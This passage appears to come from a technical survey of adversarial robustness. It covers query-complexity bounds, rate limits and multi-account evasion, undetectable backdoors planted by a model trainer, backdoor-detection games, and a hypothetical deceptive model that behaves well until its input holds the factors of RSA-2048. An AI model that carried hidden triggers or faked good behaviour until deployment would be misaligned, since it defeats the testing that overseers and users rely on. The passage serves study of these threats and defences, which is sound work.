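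How much longer reasoning helps also depends on what the model learned in training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues' attacks with adversarial images still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown, compared with 46% initially. McDonald and colleagues attacked three models that answer questions about images, with full access to their weights. They measured how unlikely each model still was to give the attacker's chosen answer after 300 steps of optimisation. For the model with the most adversarial training, a prompt telling it to ignore text in the image raised this score from 12.4 to 21.1. For the model with none, the same prompt didn't help, and the attack succeeded. Apparently, a model already confused by an altered image can't follow instructions about it, so more reasoning helps little.

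The extra computation may hardly affect whether a model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models from different families. A simple classifier given only a model's internal activity at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with up to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances). After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

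Turning reasoning on left the four models' usual decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused both more often, so none improved on both. Gluch and colleagues' active defence does not use the trained model, and it works because the calculation it does after the input arrives determines the answer. In these four models, the decision was mostly determined before the reasoning began.

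## Counting the queries an attacker needs

The owner of a commercial chatbot can limit how many queries an attacker sends, but not how much computation the attacker uses. Some guarantees therefore assume a limit only on queries and allow unlimited computation. These guarantees rely on what the attacker doesn't know about the model rather than on a hardness assumption, so they would hold even if P = NP.

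### Half of the possible damage

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale. An attacker who could query the classifier on every input would know its behaviour completely, and fewer queries give only part of that advantage.

In their game, a learner trains a classifier with two labels on m random examples. The attacker asks q questions of the form "is the label of this input 1?", choosing each one based on earlier answers. The attacker then loses access to the classifier and must commit to a plan, a rule that changes each possible input by at most r. The damage is the share of inputs from D that the plan turns into failures. An attacker who knew the classifier completely could do damage equal to the adversarial risk.

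Query complexity is the smallest number of queries, q, with which some attacker can do at least half the damage possible with full knowledge, with probability at least 99% over the random training examples. For example, if an attacker with full knowledge could cause failures on 40% of inputs, an attacker with q queries must cause failures on at least 20%.

This attacker is otherwise very strong. It has unlimited computation and knows the distribution D, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm. Only the training sample and any random choices the learner makes are secret.

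### One bit per answer

The answers determine the attacker's plan. There are at most 2^q sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans, however cleverly each question builds on earlier answers. Let s be the largest share of possible classifiers against which any single plan does enough damage, weighting each classifier by the chance that training produces it. Together, 2^q plans can succeed against a share of at most 2^q · s. An attacker who fails with probability at most κ therefore needs

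> 2^q · s ≥ 1 − κ, which means q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

The bound is high when someone who knows only the training method cannot predict where the classifier will go wrong. Głuch and Urbanke say that such a classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes, has high entropy.

Suppose s is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so no plan works against more than about one classifier in 10³⁰. With κ at 1%, the bound guarantees only about 100 queries, which a script can send in minutes. Halving s adds just one query, so guaranteeing a million queries would require an s of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If one plan prepared in advance works against 60% of the classifiers, the bound falls to one query.

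These bounds are low partly because they assume that every answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, which real answers rarely do. For the model M, each string works against only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible values of z, so the counting bound is 128 queries, far below the roughly 2¹²⁷ that guessing takes. The bound is nearly exact only for the version of M that also returns a score, although s is the same for both versions.

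The gap is large even in less extreme cases. Suppose one input in a thousand is a failure and nothing indicates which ones. For a 95% chance of finding one, the counting bound is 10 queries, but random search takes 2,996, according to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026).

More detailed statistics about the answers don't close the gap. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) consider an inspector who knows that a model is one of a known set, each with a different backdoor, and who has to find a working trigger from the labels the model returns. They built two families of models. For every query, the share of models that return each label is the same in both families, so a first query gives the same amount of information in either. In the first family, successive answers reveal different digits of the model's number. In the second, an answer may rule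 out only one model. With 48 possible models, the inspector needs 5 queries for the first family and 15 for the second. With about 1.6 million, the inspector needs 20 and 524,287.

Hwang and Seok confirmed the predicted numbers with trained image classifiers for families of up to 48 models. The inspector is a defender, but an attacker looking for somebody else's backdoor would need as many queries. If the models reveal only whether a trigger worked, both families require H − 1 queries. The quicker searches are possible only because unsuccessful answers differ, and a service could hide those differences by responding identically to every failed attempt.

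A chatbot's answer can carry much more than one bit. If an attacker has to identify one of K equally likely secrets, and no answer reveals more than I bits about the secret, the number of queries N satisfies

> N ≥ ((1 − κ) · log₂K − 1)/I

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a version of this bound from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For a 128-bit secret and κ = 1%, the bound is 126 queries if each answer reveals one bit and 13 if each reveals ten. A 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can hold about 8,300 bits, so the bound could be a single query, depending on how much the model's answers actually reveal.

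Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries it took to attack seven language models. The attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, get harmful answers, or recover text the models were supposed to have forgotten. Attackers who adapted to earlier answers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the scores the model gave to possible tokens, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. For attackers who didn't adapt, the extra information made little difference.

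The measured number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated information per answer. This is good evidence that attacks need fewer queries when users are shown more, but it doesn't establish a minimum number. The researchers compared their results with a simpler formula, log₂(1/κ)/I, which can't hold in general because a single reliable answer can settle a yes-or-no question with no chance of error. They also used estimates of I that tend to be too low, which makes the calculated minimum too high.

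### From line segments to spheres

Głuch and Urbanke applied their bound to two simple tasks. In one, inputs lie along two parallel line segments of length m, one for each label, and the learner gets 2m examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. It makes errors where chance has left a gap between examples on one segment so long that the closest example is on the other. Each gap depends only on the examples around it, so finding one gives no information about gaps far away.

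If the attacker may move points by a tenth of the distance between the segments, doing nearly all of the possible damage takes a number of queries proportional to m. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who aims to do only half the possible damage. It also concerns damage across the whole task, and finding a single failure can take far fewer queries. Suppose the segments are twice as far apart as the average spacing between examples on a segment. Moving a random point straight towards the other segment then causes a mistake about once in 40 tries, whether there are a thousand training examples or a billion.

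A classifier that separates the segments with a straight line is easier to map. The attacker can locate two points on the line by binary search, halving the interval with each query. Ten queries locate a point to within a thousandth of the initial interval, so about 20 are enough for any m. But some learning methods put the line almost exactly halfway between the segments, where no permitted change can cross it. The query complexity is then zero, because the attacker needs to do only half of the possible damage and none is possible. A low query complexity can therefore mean either that a classifier is easy to attack or that no permitted change makes it fail.

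In the other task, inputs lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A quadratic network, whose hidden units square their inputs, learns a boundary shaped like an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments with 500 dimensions, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet changes of length 0.18 could make it misclassify half of all inputs.

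Głuch and Urbanke proved that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries against a simplified version of this network. In that version, all the mistakes lie in one randomly placed round cap that covers 1% of one sphere, and the attacker again wants nearly all of the damage. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Since about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid, they expect an attack with roughly d² queries to exist. For 500 dimensions, ignoring constants, the attacker would need between 500 and 250,000 queries.

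They also showed that, for many learning methods, higher accuracy raises the number of queries. If δ is the error rate and η the adversarial risk, the bound is

> q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ))

where C·δ limits the chance that training produces a classifier that is wrong on any particular input, including the changed ones. For η = 1/2, δ = 10⁻²⁰ and C = 1, this gives 64 queries. An extraordinarily accurate classifier would have a very weak guarantee.

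Adding randomness to a finished classifier can also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that works on any classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The minimum number of queries it guarantees is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by (√d · r). For a photograph with d = 150,528 colour values, guaranteeing 1,000 queries would require r to be about 1/388,000 of the distance between the classes, ignoring constants. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that an efficient defence whose guarantee grew exponentially with d would arguably solve adversarial robustness, but nobody has found one.

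### Attackers who miss nothing

In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) set the attacker a harder task. Given n inputs, a perfect attacker must find an adversarial example for every input that has one, and must be able to do this for any target classifier in a stated class. They call the attacker efficient if the number of queries it makes is at most proportional to n.

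An auditor who wants to certify a black-box classifier faces a similar problem. A witness set for an input x is a set of points whose labels determine whether any permitted change to x alters the classifier's answer. Suppose inputs are points in a plane, the classifier divides the plane along a straight line, and an attacker may move x anywhere within a diamond centred on it. If the line cuts through the diamond, at least one corner is on the opposite side of the line from x. The four corners and x therefore form a witness set, so five queries are enough.

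If the permitted region is a disc, no finite witness set exists, because the line can always cut off a sliver that contains none of the queried points. Querying x and 23 evenly spaced points just outside the disc is enough if the auditor is allowed a small tolerance and may also reject inputs that are vulnerable only to changes up to 1% longer than permitted. Tolerance doesn't help with classifiers that, like M, treat a single unknown point differently from all the others, because no finite number of queries can rule out a failure within the disc.

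Ashtiani and colleagues also proved that an efficient perfect attacker makes robust learning easier. The learner runs the attacker on each training example and answers every query with that example's label, as a perfectly robust classifier would, then adds the queried points and their labels to the training data. If a classifier gives the same answers on all these points, the attacker will make the same queries and find no adversarial example. Because the attacker is perfect, this means none exists. Robust learning therefore becomes ordinary learning on a larger training set, about eleven times the original size if the attacker makes ten queries per example.

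The theorem requires that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, that the attacker queries only permitted changes, and that a small part of the training data is enough to reconstruct a suitable classifier. Under these conditions, robust learning needs hardly more examples than ordinary learning with noisy labels. For general classes, the best known methods can need exponentially more examples.

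The theorem also implies that if robust learning needs far more examples, no efficient perfect attacker exists. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may then matter less in practice, because adversarial examples would be hard to find. That is reassuring only about attackers who must find every adversarial example. An attacker who finds them for 90% of photographs is not perfect, and the theorem sets no minimum on the number of queries this takes.

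### What the attacker must not know

A query bound gives no protection once an attacker has the model's weights, because the attacker can run a private copy as often as they like without sending the owner any queries. This applies to every open-weight model.

Known training data has the same effect if training involves no random choices, or if the attacker knows those choices too. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker knows the learning algorithm and has unlimited computation, so with the training sample they could train the same classifier again and study it. Retraining a large language model would take an enormous amount of computation, but query complexity doesn't count computation. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no retraining, because it classifies inputs by comparing them directly with the training sample.

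Attackers can also develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target. The bound accounts for substitutes that the attacker trains with the same method on fresh data, since an attack that works on most such models makes s large. It also counts any queries the attacker uses to copy the target. But it doesn't account for a substitute that shares the target's training data, or one built from answers that other people have published.

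Substitute models can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that making an image classifier return a chosen wrong label usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the attacker sees only labels. In one experiment, using a substitute model to start the attack reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the attacks succeeded within 12 queries, so the others must have taken about 4,700 on average. A limit of 100 queries would have stopped many of these attacks, but at least half would still have succeeded.

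### Query limits and many accounts

A query bound applies to the total number of answers an attacker sees, while services usually set limits per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. They wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, not to find failures. But each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so a limit of 1,000 per account might hardly have slowed them. At that average, an attack that takes 50,000 queries would need 75 accounts.

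Limits are even less useful against attacks that take few queries. The human testers who attacked o1-preview needed between 11 and 23 attempts per success, depending on how long the model reasoned. A lifetime limit below that number of attempts would stop most ordinary customers from using the service.

Detection can help, because many attacks send long series of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes defences for image classifiers that compare each new query with earlier ones and flag close matches. Harmless series, such as stills from a security camera, can also trigger these defences, and known attacks already get past one of them. Another defence flags accounts that send many inputs close to the boundary between two labels, but by then the attacker is probably close to succeeding.

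*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that a defence for language models that grouped similar queries failed to stop repeated attacks. It also blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic, compared with 0.35% for a classifier without the grouping.

Defences that track users also depend on identifying them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) evaluates a defence that links a user's activity across sessions, and notes that a determined attacker could evade it by switching accounts. The paper suggests stronger identity or payment checks, which would make new accounts harder to get.

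If the service bans accounts when it detects an attack, the attacker may need several accounts to make enough queries. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 queries and each has a 1% chance of leading to a ban. The attacker would lose about ten accounts on average, or about 100 if the chance were 10%. The attacker keeps everything learned from the banned accounts and can continue the search from a new one. False alarms limit how strict the service can be. If 1% of harmless queries set off an alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 would trigger about ten, so a single alarm can't justify a ban.

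## How hard-to-find failures become easy to trigger

Limits on queries and computation protect a model from attackers who have to search for a failure. Somebody who already has a failing input needs only one attempt. They may have planted the failure, or the input may have become public since the developers tested the model. A search that looked infeasible can also become feasible if somebody refutes the hardness assumption behind it.

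### A failure with a key

Many organisations pay another company to train their models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on data it has kept back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor, a failure that only its maker can trigger. Snoogle then tells paying applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

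An honest company would run a training method that returns a classifier h. Snoogle runs a different method, which returns a classifier g and a secret key. With the key, a program called Activate can turn any input x into a trigger:

> Activate(x, key) = x′, where x′ is close to x and g(x′) ≠ g(x)

One way to build g uses digital signatures and works for any h. The classifier g checks whether the least significant digits of its input are a valid signature on the rest. If they are, g gives the opposite of h's answer. Otherwise it gives h's answer. In a photograph with 150,528 colour values, a 512-bit signature fits in the last bits of 512 values, and writing it there changes each of them by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

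Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so g is about as accurate as h. Anyone without Snoogle's private key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which g and h differ. Seeing earlier triggers doesn't help anyone forge a new signature, so Snoogle's customers can't make triggers for other applicants. Garg and colleagues used a valid signature to show that nobody had altered an input, but here a valid signature triggers the failure. If h is computationally robust, g is also computationally robust against everyone except the holder of the key.

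### What an auditor can see

Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of secrecy for backdoors. One is black-box undetectability, which means that no efficient auditor who can only query the classifiers can find an input on which g and h differ. The signature backdoor meets this standard. An auditor who could read g's code might notice the signature check and conclude that there was a backdoor, but still couldn't trigger it.

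A backdoor is white-box undetectable if an efficient auditor with a complete description of the model can't tell whether the company trained it honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues built such backdoors for two simple training methods. One of them, random Fourier features, uses a hidden layer of units that each compute the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Training adjusts only how the model combines the units' outputs.

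Snoogle can follow this method faithfully on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random weights. The weights look like draws from a bell curve, but along one secret direction they cluster at regular intervals, much as the inputs do in Bubeck and colleagues' artificial task. Moving an input by the right amount in that direction shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of each unit and therefore the classifier's answer. Detecting the clusters without knowing the direction would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Snoogle could even disclose the random numbers it used without revealing the backdoor.

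The other construction is for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that nobody can efficiently find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Neither construction covers deep networks such as language models.

These backdoors also limit what a verifier can do. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If that method had a white-box undetectable backdoor, there would be a second classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient algorithm could tell the two apart. A sound verifier never certifies a classifier that has failures in the region it checks, so an efficient sound verifier that certified the robust classifier would tell them apart. Therefore, no efficient sound verifier could certify the classifiers that this method produces.

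If a training method produces networks that an efficient verifier can certify, such as networks with a small Lipschitz constant, a certificate proves that no trigger within the certified radius can change the label. The bank would not need to trust Snoogle about changes within that radius, but it would still have no protection against larger ones.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client could ask the company to prove that it ran the agreed training method correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box constructions tamper only with those. The client could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, provided at least one server was honest. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training alone. A proof also wouldn't help a client who hires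 the company for its expertise and so has no agreed method to check.

Another option is to train the delivered model a little further, hoping that gradient descent will disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build signature backdoors that survive the extra training, but leave open whether the white-box backdoors can too.

The client can also add random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. This can neutralise a trigger if the client knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. But a company that knows how much noise the client will add can plant a backdoor whose trigger makes a larger change. The noise needed to stop that backdoor might make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

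### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Checking one input can be much easier than checking a whole model. Nobody can feasibly extract the failing string from the version of M that stores only a hash, but anyone watching M run would see the hashes match when the string arrived. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu of the Alignment Research Center study this task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their game has four steps:

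1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a function f from an agreed class.
2. The rules draw a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which differs from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender also sees random inputs labelled by the function it received. The order of the steps matters. Suppose the class contains the functions that return 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that returns 1 on x*, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random string. Whether it received f or f*, the defender would see a function with one random special string and an input on which that function returns 0, so it could only guess which one it had.

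With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. That chance is 1 minus roughly a constant times dε, and never less than one half. Since d also largely determines how many examples a learner needs, defence in this setting is about as hard as learning.

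The defender's winning strategy is to learn the function from m labelled examples and predict its answer on the input the defender received. If the function gives a different answer, the input is probably a trigger. The probability that the prediction is wrong is at most about d/m, and the probability that the sample contains an input the attacker altered is at most mε. If d is 1,000, ε is one in a billion and m is a million, both bounds are 0.1%. Repeating the prediction on fresh samples and taking a majority vote can reduce the total error to around one in a million, ignoring constants.

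When the defender's computation is limited, any efficiently learnable class is still efficiently defendable. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, because a defender can look inside the function. One example is decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about the input until they reach a leaf with an answer. If inputs are uniformly random bits, a defender can check an input in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once.

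The defender only needs to count the questions the tree asks. Suppose f is a tree with 1,000 leaves, ε is 10⁻¹², and the defender raises an alarm whenever the tree asks 20 or more questions. A leaf reached after 20 or more questions covers at most one input in 2²⁰, so a random input sets off a false alarm with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. To avoid the alarm, an attacker has to change the answer at a leaf that f* reaches within 19 questions. The original tree f almost always reaches a leaf for x* within 20 questions. The two trees would then disagree on every input that gives the same answers as x* to both trees' questions. That is at least one input in 2³⁹, which is more than ε allows.

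No efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size programs if two cryptographic tools exist. The first is a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled version came from. The second is a pseudorandom function with a key that the attacker can "puncture", so that the key works everywhere except at x*. To anyone with only the punctured key, the correct answer at x* looks random. The attacker builds f* from the punctured key, stores the wrong answer for x*, and scrambles the result. Even a defender who reads the whole program can't tell that the stored answer is wrong.

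Large enough neural networks can implement any such program, so no efficient defence works for every network. An efficient defence might still work for networks produced by ordinary training, which nobody has deliberately obfuscated.

### Failures that wait for a future input

A failure can also depend on information that nobody has yet. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses Christiano's example of a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has published these factors. Checking them takes one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to produce the failing input.

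The example is a deceptive model that behaves well in training so that it can do something else once deployed. Such a model needs a reliable sign that training is over, which could be the factorization of RSA-2048. If someone eventually posts the factors online, a deployed model that reads web pages may come across them without anyone attacking the model.

Any condition that is easier to check than to produce could work in the same way. For example, a model might fail only when its input contains a proof of an open conjecture. Testers know that RSA-2048 has factors, so they know that a failing input exists in that case, but they might not know whether the conjecture has a proof. A simpler condition is a date, which a model might infer from the events its input mentions.

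Computational robustness covers only inputs that somebody can produce within a fixed compute budget, but people can attack a deployed model by copying results that others used far more computation to find. The model could therefore meet the definition at release and fail years later, with no change to its weights. Any claim about attackers with a fixed budget has this gap.

Independent random failures are easier to bound. Suppose a model misbehaves with the same unknown probability each time, and every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand. After m clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next n uses is

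> n/(m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 50% over the next million. This calculation assumes that deployment is indistinguishable from testing. A model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 could pass any number of tests and then fail the first time someone supplied them.

### Searching over descriptions of inputs

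Adversarial training normally requires an adversary to produce a failing input. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a situation instead, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. Training would then penalise the model if it would misbehave in that situation.

Christiano set two conditions. It has to be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it has to be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves, if one exists. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone". No model could behave well on those, because bad behavior is part of the description.

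*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests allowing any description, α, and weighting it by how likely it is to come true:

> penalty(α) = Pr[a deployment input fits α] × Pr[the model misbehaves, given that the input fits α]

If the factors had a 20% chance of turning up during deployment and the model then had a 90% chance of misbehaving, the penalty would be 0.18. A description that could never come true would add nothing to the penalty.

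The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can run the model on the input. An overseer would have to discover from the model's internal workings that it multiplies pairs of numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. In the proposal, the overseer is a stronger system built from copies of the model, as in iterated amplification. Such an overseer should be able to recognize any condition that the model can recognize, and it can ignore conditions that the model has no way to test.

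This is circular, since copies of a deceptive model might deceive the people relying on them. One suggestion is to use an earlier version that developers still trust. If it found a problem, developers could search saved versions for when the problem first appeared and retrain from just before that point.

Relaxed adversarial training therefore replaces an infeasible search for inputs with the task of understanding a network. The white-box backdoors show that this task can be infeasible too. The inputs that trigger them can be described as inputs shifted by a certain amount in a secret direction, but no efficient overseer can discover that direction from the weights. The proposal is more promising for models that nobody built to mislead an inspector. Giving the overseer the model's training history, as the proposal recommends, could help establish that a model is of this kind.

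### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The last way a failure can become easy to find is for a hardness assumption to turn out false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, handles clauses of any fixed length, and counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found its core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

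Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that the refutation gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, or for finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true.

The speed-up also appears only for very large formulas. For n variables, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n). If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is below n only for formulas with more than 65,536 variables, and it reaches n/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, about 10⁷⁷.

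The new algorithm matters for computational robustness mainly because of its effect on one-way functions. The short signatures in Garg and colleagues' construction rely on one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, and the algorithm appears to rule out such functions when their circuits are very small.

Suppose a function f on k-bit inputs has a circuit with at most ck gates, for some constant c. To invert f on an output y, an attacker assigns a variable to every input bit and every gate, writes a few clauses for each gate that make its variable equal the gate's output, and fixes the final outputs to y. This produces a 3-SAT formula with at most (c + 1)k variables, whose solutions correspond to the inputs that f maps to y. The new algorithm can decide whether a solution exists, and the attacker can find one by fixing the input bits one at a time and rerunning the algorithm after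 each. The total time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than k, so f is not exponentially hard to invert.

The argument fails for slightly larger circuits. With k·log k gates, the exponent in the bound grows faster than k, so exhaustive search is better. The refutation therefore does not rule out the assumption that functions with larger circuits are exponentially hard.

Even for the smallest circuits, Garg and colleagues' construction needs less than exponential hardness. Suppose inverting a function on k bits takes 2^(√k) steps, which is far less than 2^k. If k is (log n)^4, the attacker needs 2^((log n)^2) steps, which equals n^(log n). This is more than any polynomial in n, while the signatures still grow no faster than a power of log n. The new algorithm takes much longer than 2^(√k) steps, so the construction can still work under a weaker assumption.

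The hashed version of M is also as safe as before in practice. A hash function such as SHA-256 needs more than 65,536 gates, so the formula would have at least that many variables. If the hidden constant is 1, the running-time bound would be at least about 2⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, compared with 2¹²⁷ for trying strings one at a time.

Other researchers soon applied the result to problems used in cryptography. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that in late October researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves. Many signature and encryption systems rely on this problem being hard. Kanno reports in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* that on 24 November another paper gave a deterministic subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms.

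For *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT derive a similar attack on some lattice systems. The attack encodes the problem as a network whose size grows only in proportion to the number of unknown bits, so the new algorithm applies. The paper does not claim that the attack is practical, and it calls the sizes at which the solver would start to help astronomical.

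### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic's July attack on the signature scheme HAWK recovered the key of HAWK-256, the smallest version. Key recovery is the most serious break of a signature scheme because it lets the attacker sign anything. If Snoogle had used such a scheme for its backdoor, anyone who could read the weights and recover the key could trigger the failure. Key recovery would also remove the protection of signed inputs.

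HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, as *AI, Crypto, and Quantum Computers* (2026) explains. The problem is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. The attack does not affect signatures that rely on other problems. Anthropic also announced results on the cipher AES, but OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) notes that these applied only to reduced versions and that no production system was compromised.

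On 30 November, Anthropic's papers on lattices became public. Much recent cryptography relies on learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. To keep keys short, the main standards use structured versions, in which the equations follow a repeating algebraic pattern. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some of these versions. For structures of size n and a fixed number of components, it takes about n^(log n) steps, with an unspecified constant in the exponent. This running time is quasi-polynomial, which is far below exponential.

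CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains why this does not break the two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The speed-up appears as n grows, but the standards fix n at 256 and increase security by adding components. At n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, but the quantum attack would actually take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even on the smallest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks needed far fewer operations and were already impractical.

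Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The white-box backdoor for random Fourier features relies on unstructured lattice problems, so the results in these papers do not expose it.

Cryptographers draw different conclusions about the structured systems. Before the papers appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, nobody could still consider the structured problems hard for quantum computers. He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, and recalled asking in 2022 why the standards bodies did not accept larger keys. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but recommends continuing to adopt the current standards at the highest security level each application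 can support. Delay would prolong the use of older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

Garg and colleagues' construction works with any secure signature scheme, so its scheme can be replaced too. But inputs signed under the old scheme lose their protection, as does any model that still accepts them.

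### Weaknesses known to a few

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI did not say which systems are weak. They said their findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

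*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes stronger advice from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. His advice suggests which systems to replace but does not confirm that anyone can break them.

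In 2022, Fortnow argued that AI would bring most of the benefits of P = NP without breaking cryptography, as he recalls on the blog Computational Complexity. The disclosure makes it less certain that cryptography will survive. A particular cryptographic system can be broken even if P ≠ NP, because each system relies on the hardness of its own narrower problem.

The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. This may give defenders time, but it also means outsiders can't judge which hardness assumptions still deserve trust. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, how much effort they put in and which systems withstood the attacks, because failed attacks are much of the evidence that a problem is hard. Goldwasser (2026) likewise argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing strengthens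 cryptography.

Secrecy also affects who can find failures like the one Christiano describes. If one of the undisclosed methods could factor numbers as large as RSA-2048, the people who had it could produce the failing input and test models for the failure, while everyone else's tests would still miss it.

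## Measured attack costs in AI systems

To estimate how hard it is to make a commercial chatbot fail, developers and official testers have people or programs try, since no theorem gives the difficulty. They record the hours to a first failure, the number of attempts, the computation used, or the bounty a company paid for the discovery.

### What a search can establish

A successful attack sets an upper bound on how hard a system is to break. If a tester breaks it in seven hours, somebody with a better method might need only minutes. A failed search sets a lower bound, but only for people who search in the same way with similar tools and knowledge.

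A simple model gives failed searches a number. Suppose testers of a certain kind find failures at a constant rate, one every m hours on average, so that the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/m). As with clean tests on random inputs, a fruitless search of T hours then supports the following claim with 95% confidence:

> average time to find a failure ≥ T/3

If testers find no failures in 300 hours, that supports a claim that finding one takes at least 100 hours on average. The bound applies only to testers like those who took part, which is why Dai put little trust in red teams. It also assumes that testers are as likely to find a failure in the last hour as in the first, although people run out of ideas.

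The average time per failure found should include the hours of testers who found nothing. Suppose ten testers have up to eight hours each. Four find one failure each after two hours and stop, while the other six use all eight hours and find nothing. The successful testers took two hours each, but the group spent 56 hours on four failures, or 14 hours per failure.

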